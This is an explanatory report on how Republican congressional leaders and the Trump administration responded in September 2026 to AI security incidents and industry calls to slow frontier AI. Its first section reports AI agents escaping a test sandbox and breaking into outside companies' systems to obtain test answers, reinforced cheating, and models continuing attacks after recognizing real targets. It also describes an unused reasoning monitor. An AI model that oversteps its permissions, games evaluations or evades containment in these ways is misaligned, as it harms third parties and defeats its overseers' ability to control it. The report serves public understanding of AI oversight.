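# Republican leaders in Congress on AI security and competition with China, September 2026

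## What prompted the debate and who decides in Congress

In September 2026 the Republican leaders in Congress said that the most advanced artificial intelligence needed security checks and that the United States must not lose its lead over China in building it. They issued no joint declaration, but set out their positions over several weeks in separate statements, meetings, letters and draft bills. They disagreed about who should do the checking and whether a law should require it. They had taken up the subject because AI systems had broken into other organizations' computers during tests and several heads of AI companies had asked for a slower pace of AI development.

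The debate is about *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a handful of companies, called frontier developers, train these models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI). Their models increasingly work as *agents*. Given a goal, an agent plans the steps, writes and runs code, and can work for hours or days without a person approving each action.

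*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against its operators' instructions in ways they cannot promptly detect or stop. This can happen when an agent pursues an ordinary task too persistently, using means nobody allowed, and nobody notices in time. The system does not need ambitions of its own.

### The incidents of July and August 2026

The incidents all happened during tests of how well AI models can break into computers. Companies run these tests before releasing a model to learn what protections the public version will need. Staff switch off many of the usual safeguards and give the model a target inside a sealed-off practice environment (a sandbox).

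On July 16 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype had escaped a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access, and had searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers to the test.

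OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, gave the full account. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took complete control of one of them, obtained a limited amount of private data and acquired credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An earlier OpenAI update reported that they had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Accounts differ on whether the agents obtained the test answers. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, reported on NPR that Hugging Face had stopped them before they reached the answers, while OpenAI's first disclosure said they took test solutions directly from a production database. OpenAI's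 version is probably more accurate, because the company could see its models' logs.

OpenAI mostly blamed itself. Its training had reinforced complicated forms of cheating. The agents also rarely gave up, even on exercises that may have had no solution. They improvised a message board to share discoveries, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. The company had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimated that the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An internal team had seen some of the behavior in late May, and the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know how much it mattered.

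This case fits the definition of loss of control fairly well. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and one of them wrote in its recorded reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized." OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, nine days after an agent first collected Hugging Face credentials and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The company called the incident a "warning shot".

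Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covered 141,006 test runs and identified six in which Anthropic's Claude models had broken into real systems at three organizations. At the first, Claude extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live company data. The second, a security company, lost credentials when its scanner installed a malicious software package that Claude had published. At the third, Claude compromised an internet-facing application. The earliest of the six runs was in April. Anthropic had reached two of the organizations by July 30, and neither had noticed the break-in.

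Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. Claude had orders to break into a target and mistook real companies for part of the exercise, so Anthropic classed the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, the work of making a model's behavior match what people intend. That seems right for most of the runs, but not quite all. In the four runs against the first organization, an older model recognized that the system was real and continued anyway. In the third case, the newest model stopped once it recognized this.

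Meta disclosed a similar case on August 5 and gave few details. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in a third party's service. The technology publication The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the victim's internal environment. Irregular replied that this was the same fault Anthropic had already described, and that it involved no sandbox escape or sophisticated attack. OpenAI also acknowledged that a misconfiguration by Irregular had let models reach the internet in outside tests involving its models.

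Agents defeated their containment in one of the summer's cases, while in several others people had failed to secure it properly. Politicians often spoke of these cases together, but they call for different remedies. Better-run test environments would have prevented the Anthropic and Meta breaches, whereas OpenAI's agents broke through a sandbox that the company had tested and believed secure. Huo also reported that researchers worried less about agents going rogue than about criminals and hostile states getting the same hacking abilities.

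The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* pointed out that no regulator had caught any of these incidents, and that nearly every fact Congress was asking about had first appeared in a blog post from the company responsible. More reports followed, including six cases that OpenAI announced on September 17, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026).

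### A resignation and an essay

In August, the breaches led to letters and requests for briefings. In the second week of September, a resignation triggered a change of mood in Washington.

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (*Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than any human.) His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

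Coxon argued that the companies' safety work was too weak to withstand competitive pressure, not that they were faking it (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He said researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. The figure is a personal estimate, but Hubinger's position made it hard to dismiss as the complaint of a disgruntled employee.

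Congress reacted within days. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described the alarm there on September 11. According to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026), people familiar with negotiations over a bipartisan Senate safety bill told the news site Semafor that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive for the bill.

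On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower AI development. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because AI itself was doing more of the work of building the next models, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face breach. He conceded that the breach had hurt no one and cost little, but he worried that a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could, within six to twelve months, take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

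He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, partly because antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves.
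- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, so far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep improving their models but take the time to make each one safe, and that outsiders would confirm they had done so. He wrote that the United States should slow down by no more than the lead its companies hold over Chinese ones, because slowing further would let projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead. On this point he was closer to the Republican leaders than the headlines implied.

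Anthropic went further than the essay's first step. Its public policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block those that prove unsafe (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). She also called for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China.

Three rivals replied the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). An hour after the essay appeared, Musk wrote "Dario is right" but promised nothing specific. At 12:30 p.m., Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators. In the evening, Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said that the details needed work. Reports that the biggest laboratories had agreed to slow down were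 therefore overstated, since by that evening two companies had promised to let inspectors in but nobody had specified a pace.

Meta did not join them. By September 16, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had opposed a coordinated slowdown, arguing that each company already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) includes his reply along with others. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" and the idea of embedded evaluators, but did not want a handful of companies in charge of the effort. Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, makes most AI chips, saw no need for new laws.

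Some critics thought the appeal was self-interested. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI had just postponed its own offering, citing safety work. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared the two companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the appeal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established firms from competitors. Whether or not the suspicion was fair, the Republicans who now had to respond took it seriously.

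### Who could act

To become federal law, a bill must pass the House of Representatives and the Senate with the same text, and then be signed by the president. In September 2026, Republicans controlled both chambers, and President Donald Trump was also a Republican. His administration was arranging voluntary reviews of new AI models with the companies, but only Congress could require every developer to undergo such reviews and attach new penalties to them.

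In practice, Speaker Mike Johnson of Louisiana decides which bills reach the House floor and when the House meets. Members can bypass him with a discharge petition, but that takes 218 signatures, a majority of the House, and normally works only for a bill that has spent 30 legislative days in committee. The minority party cannot call official hearings or issue subpoenas on its own. When House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wanted the heads of the AI companies to testify under oath in August, they had to ask Johnson in writing.

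No single House committee owns AI:

- Energy and Commerce handles interstate commerce and consumer protection, which gives it the broadest claim on a general safety law.
- Science, Space, and Technology oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that develops technical standards and ways of measuring whether products meet them.
- Homeland Security covers the defense of civilian networks. It asked Altman for a briefing on August 3, and a week later The Next Web found that this was still the only formal request with a committee behind it.
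- Judiciary is responsible for antitrust law, including any exemption that would let AI companies agree to slow down together.
- Foreign Affairs deals with export controls, such as those on advanced chips.

A select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party can investigate, but it cannot send bills to the floor. The Speaker can refer a broad bill to several committees at once, and each can then change or delay it.

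John Thune of South Dakota, the majority leader, sets the Senate's schedule. Ted Cruz of Texas chairs the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where a bill on AI would normally start. Both men were negotiating the safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, whom they needed because of the Senate's rules.

The Senate passes bills by simple majority, but it first has to end debate. Unless all senators agree to move on, this takes a separate vote called *cloture*, which requires 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 senators can block most bills. Certain budget bills are exempt, but a law on testing AI models would be very unlikely to qualify. Republicans held 53 seats after the 2024 elections, so even a united party needed seven votes from outside it. The Senate can also pass a measure quickly by *unanimous consent*, without a recorded vote, but any senator can block this by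 objecting.

Cloture is also slow. After senators file the motion, a full day of session must pass before the vote, and up to 30 more hours of debate can follow. Opponents can force the Senate to go through this process twice, first on whether to take up the bill and then on the bill itself.

Congress had almost no time to act before the midterm elections on November 3. Every House seat and about a third of the Senate were up for election, and members wanted to be at home campaigning. On Monday, September 14, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that the House was due to recess from the end of that week through early November. A group of House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. In the Senate, the people who spoke to Semafor considered the bill by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar the only realistic chance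 of passing a safety law before the election. They expected it to be introduced that week at the earliest, which would have left about five days for committee work, votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

The election could also change who controlled the House. LaCasse noted that Democrats were already preparing a select committee on AI, with subpoena power, in case they won the House back, though Democrats on committees that oversaw AI might resist. After the election, the outgoing Congress could return for a *lame-duck session* before its term ended on January 3, 2027. Any bill that had not passed by then would lapse.

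## The oversight Republican leaders announced and what came of it

On September 15, Johnson, Thune and Cruz spoke separately to reporters about AI. Johnson talked about a meeting with executives, and Thune and Cruz talked about a bill whose text they had not released. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch that day.

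In April, two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino of New York (House Homeland Security) and John Moolenaar of Michigan (the select committee on China), opened a joint inquiry into Chinese AI models (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). But in dealing with the American companies whose models had broken into other organizations, Republicans acted individually or in pairs with a Democrat, and almost nothing they did could force a company to respond.

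| Date (2026) | Who acted | Action | Power to compel | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 31, announced August 3 | Andy Ogles, a House subcommittee chairman, with Democrat Delia Ramirez | Asked OpenAI for a briefing | None | Unclear whether OpenAI gave it |
| September 15 | Mike Johnson | Promised to summon AI executives to the White House | None | Meeting on September 29 |
| September 15 | Ted Cruz | Spoke of a possible committee markup | None until a bill becomes law | No sign of a markup |
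| September 16 | John Kennedy | Planned to seek unanimous consent for a "kill switch" bill | None until it becomes law | Not law |
| September 24 | Todd Young | Asked for National Security Council talks with developers | None | No known reply |
| November 17 | Mike Rounds, with Democrat Maria Cantwell | Asked a White House task force to organize cyber defense | None | No known reply |
| Week of November 30 | House and Senate committees | Questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips reaching China | Subpoenas available | Subpoenas for Nvidia's board under discussion |

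### What a request, a hearing and a subpoena can compel

Any member of Congress can write to a company to request documents or a briefing. The company may refuse, answer in part or answer late. Briefings are usually private and not under oath, but knowingly lying to a committee's investigation is still a crime.

A hearing is a formal committee session, normally held in public. The chair decides whether to hold one and whom to invite, and witnesses may decline. Witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution for perjury, but the oath does not require them to bring their company's records.

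A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Depending on the committee's rules, either the committee votes to issue one or the chair issues it alone. If the recipient ignores it, the full House or Senate can vote to hold that person in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. A conviction can mean up to a year in jail, but the threat is weaker when the administration sides with the recipient. Congress can also ask a court to enforce the order, which often takes months or years. Most companies comply or negotiate well before that point, and a chair can often get more from them by mentioning a subpoena than by sending a polite letter.

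### The briefing request to OpenAI

The request to Altman that the House Homeland Security Committee announced on August 3 came from Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chairs its cybersecurity subcommittee, and Ramirez of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat. Their letter, which House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published, has no list of questions, demand for documents or deadline. They thanked Altman in advance for his "prompt attention", and the announcement, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026), gave the timing as "as soon as possible". The two members wanted to discuss how OpenAI's models had overcome the controls on them and why the company had failed to notice in real time. They also raised the problem that the safeguards companies build into their models can stop defenders from using those models to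 investigate an attack. They closed by saying they looked forward to "working with industry".

It is unclear whether the briefing took place. It may well have happened in private, since the company was already in regular contact with the committee. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported that both companies had briefed the committee in April and that Garbarino had been hosting private roundtables with technology executives. In private briefings, companies can speak more freely about unpatched weaknesses, and staff can ask technical questions that would get lost in a televised hearing. But the public and members outside the room learn nothing from them.

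The same committee had reacted differently to an earlier incident. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that a Chinese cyber operation had used AI to do part of its work autonomously, Garbarino, Ogles and a third Republican chairman asked Anthropic, Google and a smaller firm to testify at a hearing three weeks later. They announced the request in *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). In the summer of 2026, when the attack came from an American company's own model rather than a Chinese operation, the subcommittee asked for a briefing. The August recess may explain part of the difference.

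Ogles's subcommittee had also held a hearing on frontier models and cybersecurity on June 4, six weeks before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. Hendrix (2026), in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, lists the witnesses as a Google vice president, the head of an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum, the founder of a security company and an analyst from a digital rights group. No chief executive of a frontier developer testified. The committee's own account, *AI Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026), emphasized the secure development and deployment of American AI as a way to stay ahead of cyber risks. House Republicans were therefore already in the habit of linking security with American leadership before September.

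### What the Democrats asked for

On August 10, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), a group of 19 House Democrats, asked Johnson to "immediately" schedule open hearings at which the chief executives of the largest AI companies would answer under oath and independent experts would also testify. They wanted the hearings to cover what caused the breaches, whether the companies were negligent and what regulation was needed to prevent a repeat.

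Johnson had already met one of the proposed witnesses, Altman, who visited Washington in June and urged Congress to fund AI testing rather than require government approval of models. The Next Web reported that Johnson called their meeting very good and productive and described a "light touch" framework. The hearings the Democrats requested appear never to have taken place.

Casar's office sent two other letters that day, directly to the companies. Twenty-nine members signed the one asking OpenAI to answer 23 questions by August 24. They asked how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its limits, whether any model had left instructions to help later copies escape, and whether the models OpenAI previewed for the White House belonged to the same family as those in the breach. Twenty-two members signed a similar letter to Anthropic. The Next Web thought these questions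 came closer to the evidence than the request for a hearing did, and they did not depend on a Republican chair.

Anthropic replied on August 24 and OpenAI on August 31, a week late. In his response to Anthropic, Casar (2026) complained that the company had released no logs and had not fully answered most of the questions. It had not said how often its models had acted outside their authorized environments, or which internal systems a compromised model could reach. Anthropic had assured him that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the breaches, but Casar pointed out that nobody outside the company could check this without the logs. In a letter to Altman the same day, September 2, Casar (2026) also called OpenAI's reply insufficient, and his first complaint was again the missing logs.

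The Democrats' letters produced some information. In its reply, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos 5 model had correctly recognized that publishing its malicious package would be a real attack if the environment were real, and had then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic also said that it had run follow-up experiments, though it gave few results. It had meanwhile committed to an independent review by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. But the companies chose what to disclose. A subpoena for the logs, which only the Republican majority could issue, would have addressed that problem more directly than putting Altman or Amodei under oath, because chief executives can truthfully say that they do not know the technical details. The strongest Republican demand about OpenAI's records in those weeks came from 15 state attorneys general, who told the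 company to preserve everything it had on the incident.

The Democrats' request to delay the September recess met a similar response. House Republicans had already planned a narrow agenda. On September 2, *House Republicans may stick around — but not for AI work* (Wu, 2026) reported that the rest of the session would probably deal only with must-pass bills, such as the annual defense policy bill. Mike Simpson, an Idaho Republican, doubted that the House could take up AI data centers before the end of the year. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay came the following week. In their appeal to Johnson, which CBS News quoted on September 14, the Democrats granted that "reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate AI but insisted that Congress had to act. Johnson showed no sign of agreeing, and on September 15 he told reporters that the companies could regulate themselves.

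### Promises in the Senate

Thune told reporters on September 15 that he thought his bill was the right approach, but added, "we'll see" whether it "gets any traction". John Barrasso of Wyoming, who counts votes as majority whip, said he did not expect a solution to reach a vote, given the short session and the party's other priorities. None reached a vote that month.

Cruz said that the Commerce Committee was "working hard" on a possible *markup* about AI, a session in which committee members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. A markup is usually the first test of a bill's support. Cruz made it conditional on bipartisan agreement, which was not close. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the talks on the bill, Roll Call reported. She opposed a light-touch approach and would not accept a weak federal standard that overrode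 state laws. As chairman, Cruz did not strictly need her vote, but a bill that divided the committee would have had a harder time getting the 60 votes it needed on the floor.

Two weeks later Cruz was still working on the bill with Thune and Klobuchar. On December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals on frontier AI in Congress, and the senators' bill was not among them. The markup probably never happened, at least not on this bill.

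John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to bypass the committee. He planned to ask the Senate on September 16 to pass his bill by unanimous consent, and was unsure whether anyone would object. The bill would require an AI "kill switch" that companies rather than the government would control. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too. It is unclear what became of his request, but the bill did not become law.

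### The letters of September 24

Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, turned to the executive branch instead, writing to Secretary of State Marco Rubio on September 24. He asked for formal discussions between the National Security Council and AI developers and cybersecurity experts. The council is the president's main forum for security policy, and the secretary of state sits on it by law. Young wanted its members to understand the threats better, and he warned that AI-enabled attacks could target hospitals and electric grids. *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026) reported the letter the same day.

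Young made a modest request, asking officials to talk to companies, not to test their models or restrict them. But he was a Republican senator telling a Republican administration that its security officials needed to know more, ten days after Trump had dismissed the alarm about AI as a "hoax". It is unclear whether Rubio replied. Indiana's other senator, Jim Banks, had written to Rubio and four other senior officials in May. His office's *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026) shows that he praised their handling of the new threats and urged a strategic approach to both those risks and competition with China.

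The Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan House group, also wrote on September 24 to Trump, who was meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The group, led by Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Tom Suozzi, a New York Democrat, urged him to seek closer coordination with China on AI safety, including testing and incident reporting. It also wanted clear consequences for AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure. Unlike Johnson, the group saw no conflict between these steps and technological leadership. But its co-chairs could only make requests because they do not run committees or the House floor.

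### The White House meeting

Johnson said on September 15 that he and Trump "are summoning" AI leaders to the White House, possibly within a week. Despite that wording, neither man used any legal power to make the executives attend, and they came as guests.

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) described a September 29 lunch at which Trump, several cabinet members and Johnson hosted Huang of Nvidia, Zuckerberg of Meta, Amodei of Anthropic, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and others. Musk joined Trump, Johnson, Huang and Zuckerberg in front of the press afterwards. Johnson was the only member of Congress Roll Call named as a participant. At least two of the guests, Amodei and Zuckerberg, ran companies whose models had been involved in the summer's breaches, and the Democrats had wanted such executives to testify in public and under oath.

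Speaking in the White House driveway, Johnson said that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel on this". He did not commit to a bill, and said lawmakers would "continue to assess and further deliberate in the days ahead". He talked mostly about the companies' agreement, which he described as a statement of principles with "robust internal controls" and several layers of internal and outside review. Later that day the White House released the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary document that Trump and the executives had signed.

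The meeting produced a result faster than any committee had. Johnson could reasonably argue that the companies' signed promise in September was worth more than a bill that might fail in December. But he had not called for a hearing or set a date for Congress to check whether the companies were keeping their word. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who was retiring from the Senate, doubted that one meeting could settle the matter and saw it as a way of "getting the process started".

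The same day in the Senate, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill creating a federal AI safety board. Cruz objected, which blocked it. His objection does not prove that he opposed every safety law, because the bill did not yet have a number and few senators of either party would let something so far-reaching pass without committee review. Cruz said that Congress must not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner", though his own committee could have examined the bill.

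Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who had co-sponsored Warner's bill, told reporters that the Senate should return to Washington if AI caused a catastrophe before the election. Otherwise, he said, Congress should take up the issue in the lame-duck session.

### The election and the lame-duck session

Democrats won the midterm elections of November 3 and will take control of Congress in January, Hashim and colleagues reported. The Republican chairs will then no longer control hearings and subpoenas. Trump can still veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that the likelihood of a veto would push the new majority toward light-touch rules. Cato favors that outcome, but a safety law would indeed need many Republican votes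 to pass without Trump's signature.

In the old Congress's last weeks, two senators sent another letter, and committees held aggressive hearings on one subject. On November 17 Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton also chairs the Super Intelligence Task Force, a White House body on advanced AI. The senators' letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published, cited several recent events:

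- In October, AI had uncovered decades-old flaws in PHP, software that millions of websites use, and some governments and companies had shut down their sites to repair them.
- Major American banks had found unauthorized AI agents in customer accounts and could not always tell whether the customer had sent them.
- Cyberattacks in Japan had caused large data breaches.
- In a security test by the AI company Cohere, a Chinese model had tried to connect to a server in China without authorization, though the senators acknowledged that this did not establish malicious intent.

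In a letter, Cantwell and Rounds asked the task force to bring together developers, security firms, infrastructure operators and federal agencies so that defenders could find and repair weaknesses before attackers used them. Greig and Smalley (2026) covered the letter the next day in *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*. According to the press release *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, Rounds chairs the Senate Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, which gives his signature some weight. But the letter left it to the executive branch to act. The task force, not Congress, gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

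At hearings in the week of November 30, House and Senate committees questioned Huang about Nvidia chips that had reached China through a company called Megaspeed. He said he had not known of the diversion. Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, accused him of "very willful blindness". Talks had begun on subpoenas for Nvidia's board, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17.

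Congress's treatment of Huang weakens the explanation that it had no time. Within a few weeks of the election, a Republican Congress had brought in the head of one of the world's most valuable companies and begun to discuss compulsion. The cases are not quite alike, because the chip inquiry concerned possible violations of existing export rules, while no law clearly covered what the frontier developers had done in their tests. But Republicans had oversight powers and used them when they saw China gaining an advantage.

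Congress had passed no AI safety law by December 6, but members had put forward three measures that would each let the federal government block a dangerous model. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate. In the House, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy released a draft of the SAFE AI Act for comment but had not yet formally introduced it. Lori Trahan revised her FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had co-led the original FRONTIER Act, was still talking to Trahan but had not signed on to the new version, so Maloy was the only Republican sponsor of any of the three.

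## The view of Johnson and Trump that companies should police themselves

Speaker Johnson set out his position over three days, starting the morning after Amodei's essay appeared. On Sunday, September 13, Jake Tapper of CNN pressed him about the executives who wanted a slower pace. "If they want to slow that down, that's fine," Johnson replied, as Murphy reported in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (2026). But he said Congress had to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium", meaning a legal halt to AI development. He argued that a halt would let China overtake the United States.

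Johnson gave Tapper other reasons, reported in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026). He said the companies had a corporate responsibility to make their products safe and could stop work whenever they liked. He also said that they disagreed about what the guardrails should be, and that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people building the technology. He wanted the executives and the politicians to "go in a big room, close the door and sort this out", according to ChinaTechNews' *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026), a repost of a Fox News story.

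On NBC the same day, Johnson conceded that "some guardrails, some safety measures" were necessary to keep AI from running away. He said he would call the House back to vote "if we had a solution". On Monday evening he told reporters that "we may need to do something", but said that guardrails already existed and that Congress was not the expert because it was not in the laboratories. Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026), in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*, noted that Johnson had said on a podcast that he had never used an AI chatbot. On Tuesday he called the fears of human extinction overstated and said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate."

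This is a reasonable position, at least as a starting point. A company can change a safeguard in days, while Congress may need years to correct a bad law. Even specialists had not agreed on what a safe development process looks like, so a law written in a panic could easily require the wrong thing. No law obliges a company to release its next model by a certain date, so if Amodei and Altman thought they were going too fast, they could slow down without anyone's permission.

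### Trump's posts and Vance's remarks

Trump rejected the appeal for a slowdown more sharply. In Ireland on September 13, he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins". In a series of posts on Truth Social the next day, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and compared it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, according to *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026). In another post, quoted in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), he mocked the idea of robots "marching into our Cities". He also phoned Huang during a live interview at a technology conference in Los Angeles and repeated the message to the audience over the speaker.

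Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". Reuters summarized this in *Trump says there is a ‘sick conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026) as a claim that the United States could regulate and prosecute them. At the United Nations on September 22, Trump repeated his opposition to new rules and again pointed to law enforcement, as Rozen and Slattery reported in *Trump says US Justice Department could rein in AI companies if needed* (2026).

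Vice President JD Vance was less dismissive of the risks but distrusted the companies' request for rules. On September 14 he told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about so many frontier companies "begging the government to regulate them", and that it looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse". He did not say what hidden motive he suspected. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026) reports that in the same exchange he said the administration wanted to "regulate smartly" and that Congress and the White House should ideally agree on any rules so that they would last.

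He put it more bluntly on the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he told the companies, according to Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026). He said that if it was too late to stop, they should build defenses and give them to the businesses that needed them.

Between them, the three men made four arguments: the danger is overstated, the companies know best how to handle it, current law is enough, and firms may want rules that shut out their rivals. These arguments are not entirely consistent. For example, the companies would have nothing to police if the danger were a hoax.

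### Whether the danger is overstated

The skeptics have a reasonable case. The summer's breaches did little damage. Nobody, Hubinger included, has a reliable method for estimating the chance that AI kills everyone. Troy Downing, a Montana Republican who worked as a research scientist at New York University and then founded an online calendar company, saw a "false sense of urgency". Even Thune, who wanted a law, complained that some people always talk up the worst case.

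By October 2, Vance had compared the excitement about AI and the attempts to regulate it to governments' responses to the pandemic, according to Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026). Many Republicans learned from Covid that emergency measures rest on uncertain forecasts and then outlast the emergency. That is a decent argument against a moratorium on AI development, but a poor one against testing models before release, because testing is more like watching for new diseases than closing schools.

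Trump mostly argued against the most extreme warnings, such as robots marching into cities, but the case for a safety law does not depend on them. Amodei was more immediately worried about an internet-wide botnet run by AI agents. The first reason to take that seriously is an attack that OpenAI has admitted and described in detail. Amodei may be wrong about how soon agents could build such a botnet, but Trump's posts offered no evidence against him, and comparing the warnings to an impeachment does not help anyone judge what an AI agent can do.

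Trump also treated two disputes as one when he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against "AI and Data Centers". Many people oppose data centers because of electricity bills and land use, and may have no opinion on whether AI agents can escape a sandbox. Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump blamed Democrats for the panic. Democrats in Congress did amplify it, but it started with warnings from inside the companies.

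Johnson's milder claim, that talk of extinction is exaggerated, is easier to defend. But someone can accept it and still want protection against agents that break into hospitals or banks, so the claim is not a reason to leave the matter to the companies.

### What the companies know that Congress does not

Johnson was right that the expertise is in the laboratories. Several of his colleagues agreed, among them Ralph Norman of South Carolina, who said of AI, "It's too complex a subject." Jimmy Patronis of Florida thought AI needed oversight and a kill switch but doubted that Congress could tell a new industry how to proceed. He instead proposed repealing Section 230, the law that protects online companies from liability for what their users post. Repeal would probably do little about rogue agents, since they belong to the companies and not to the users.

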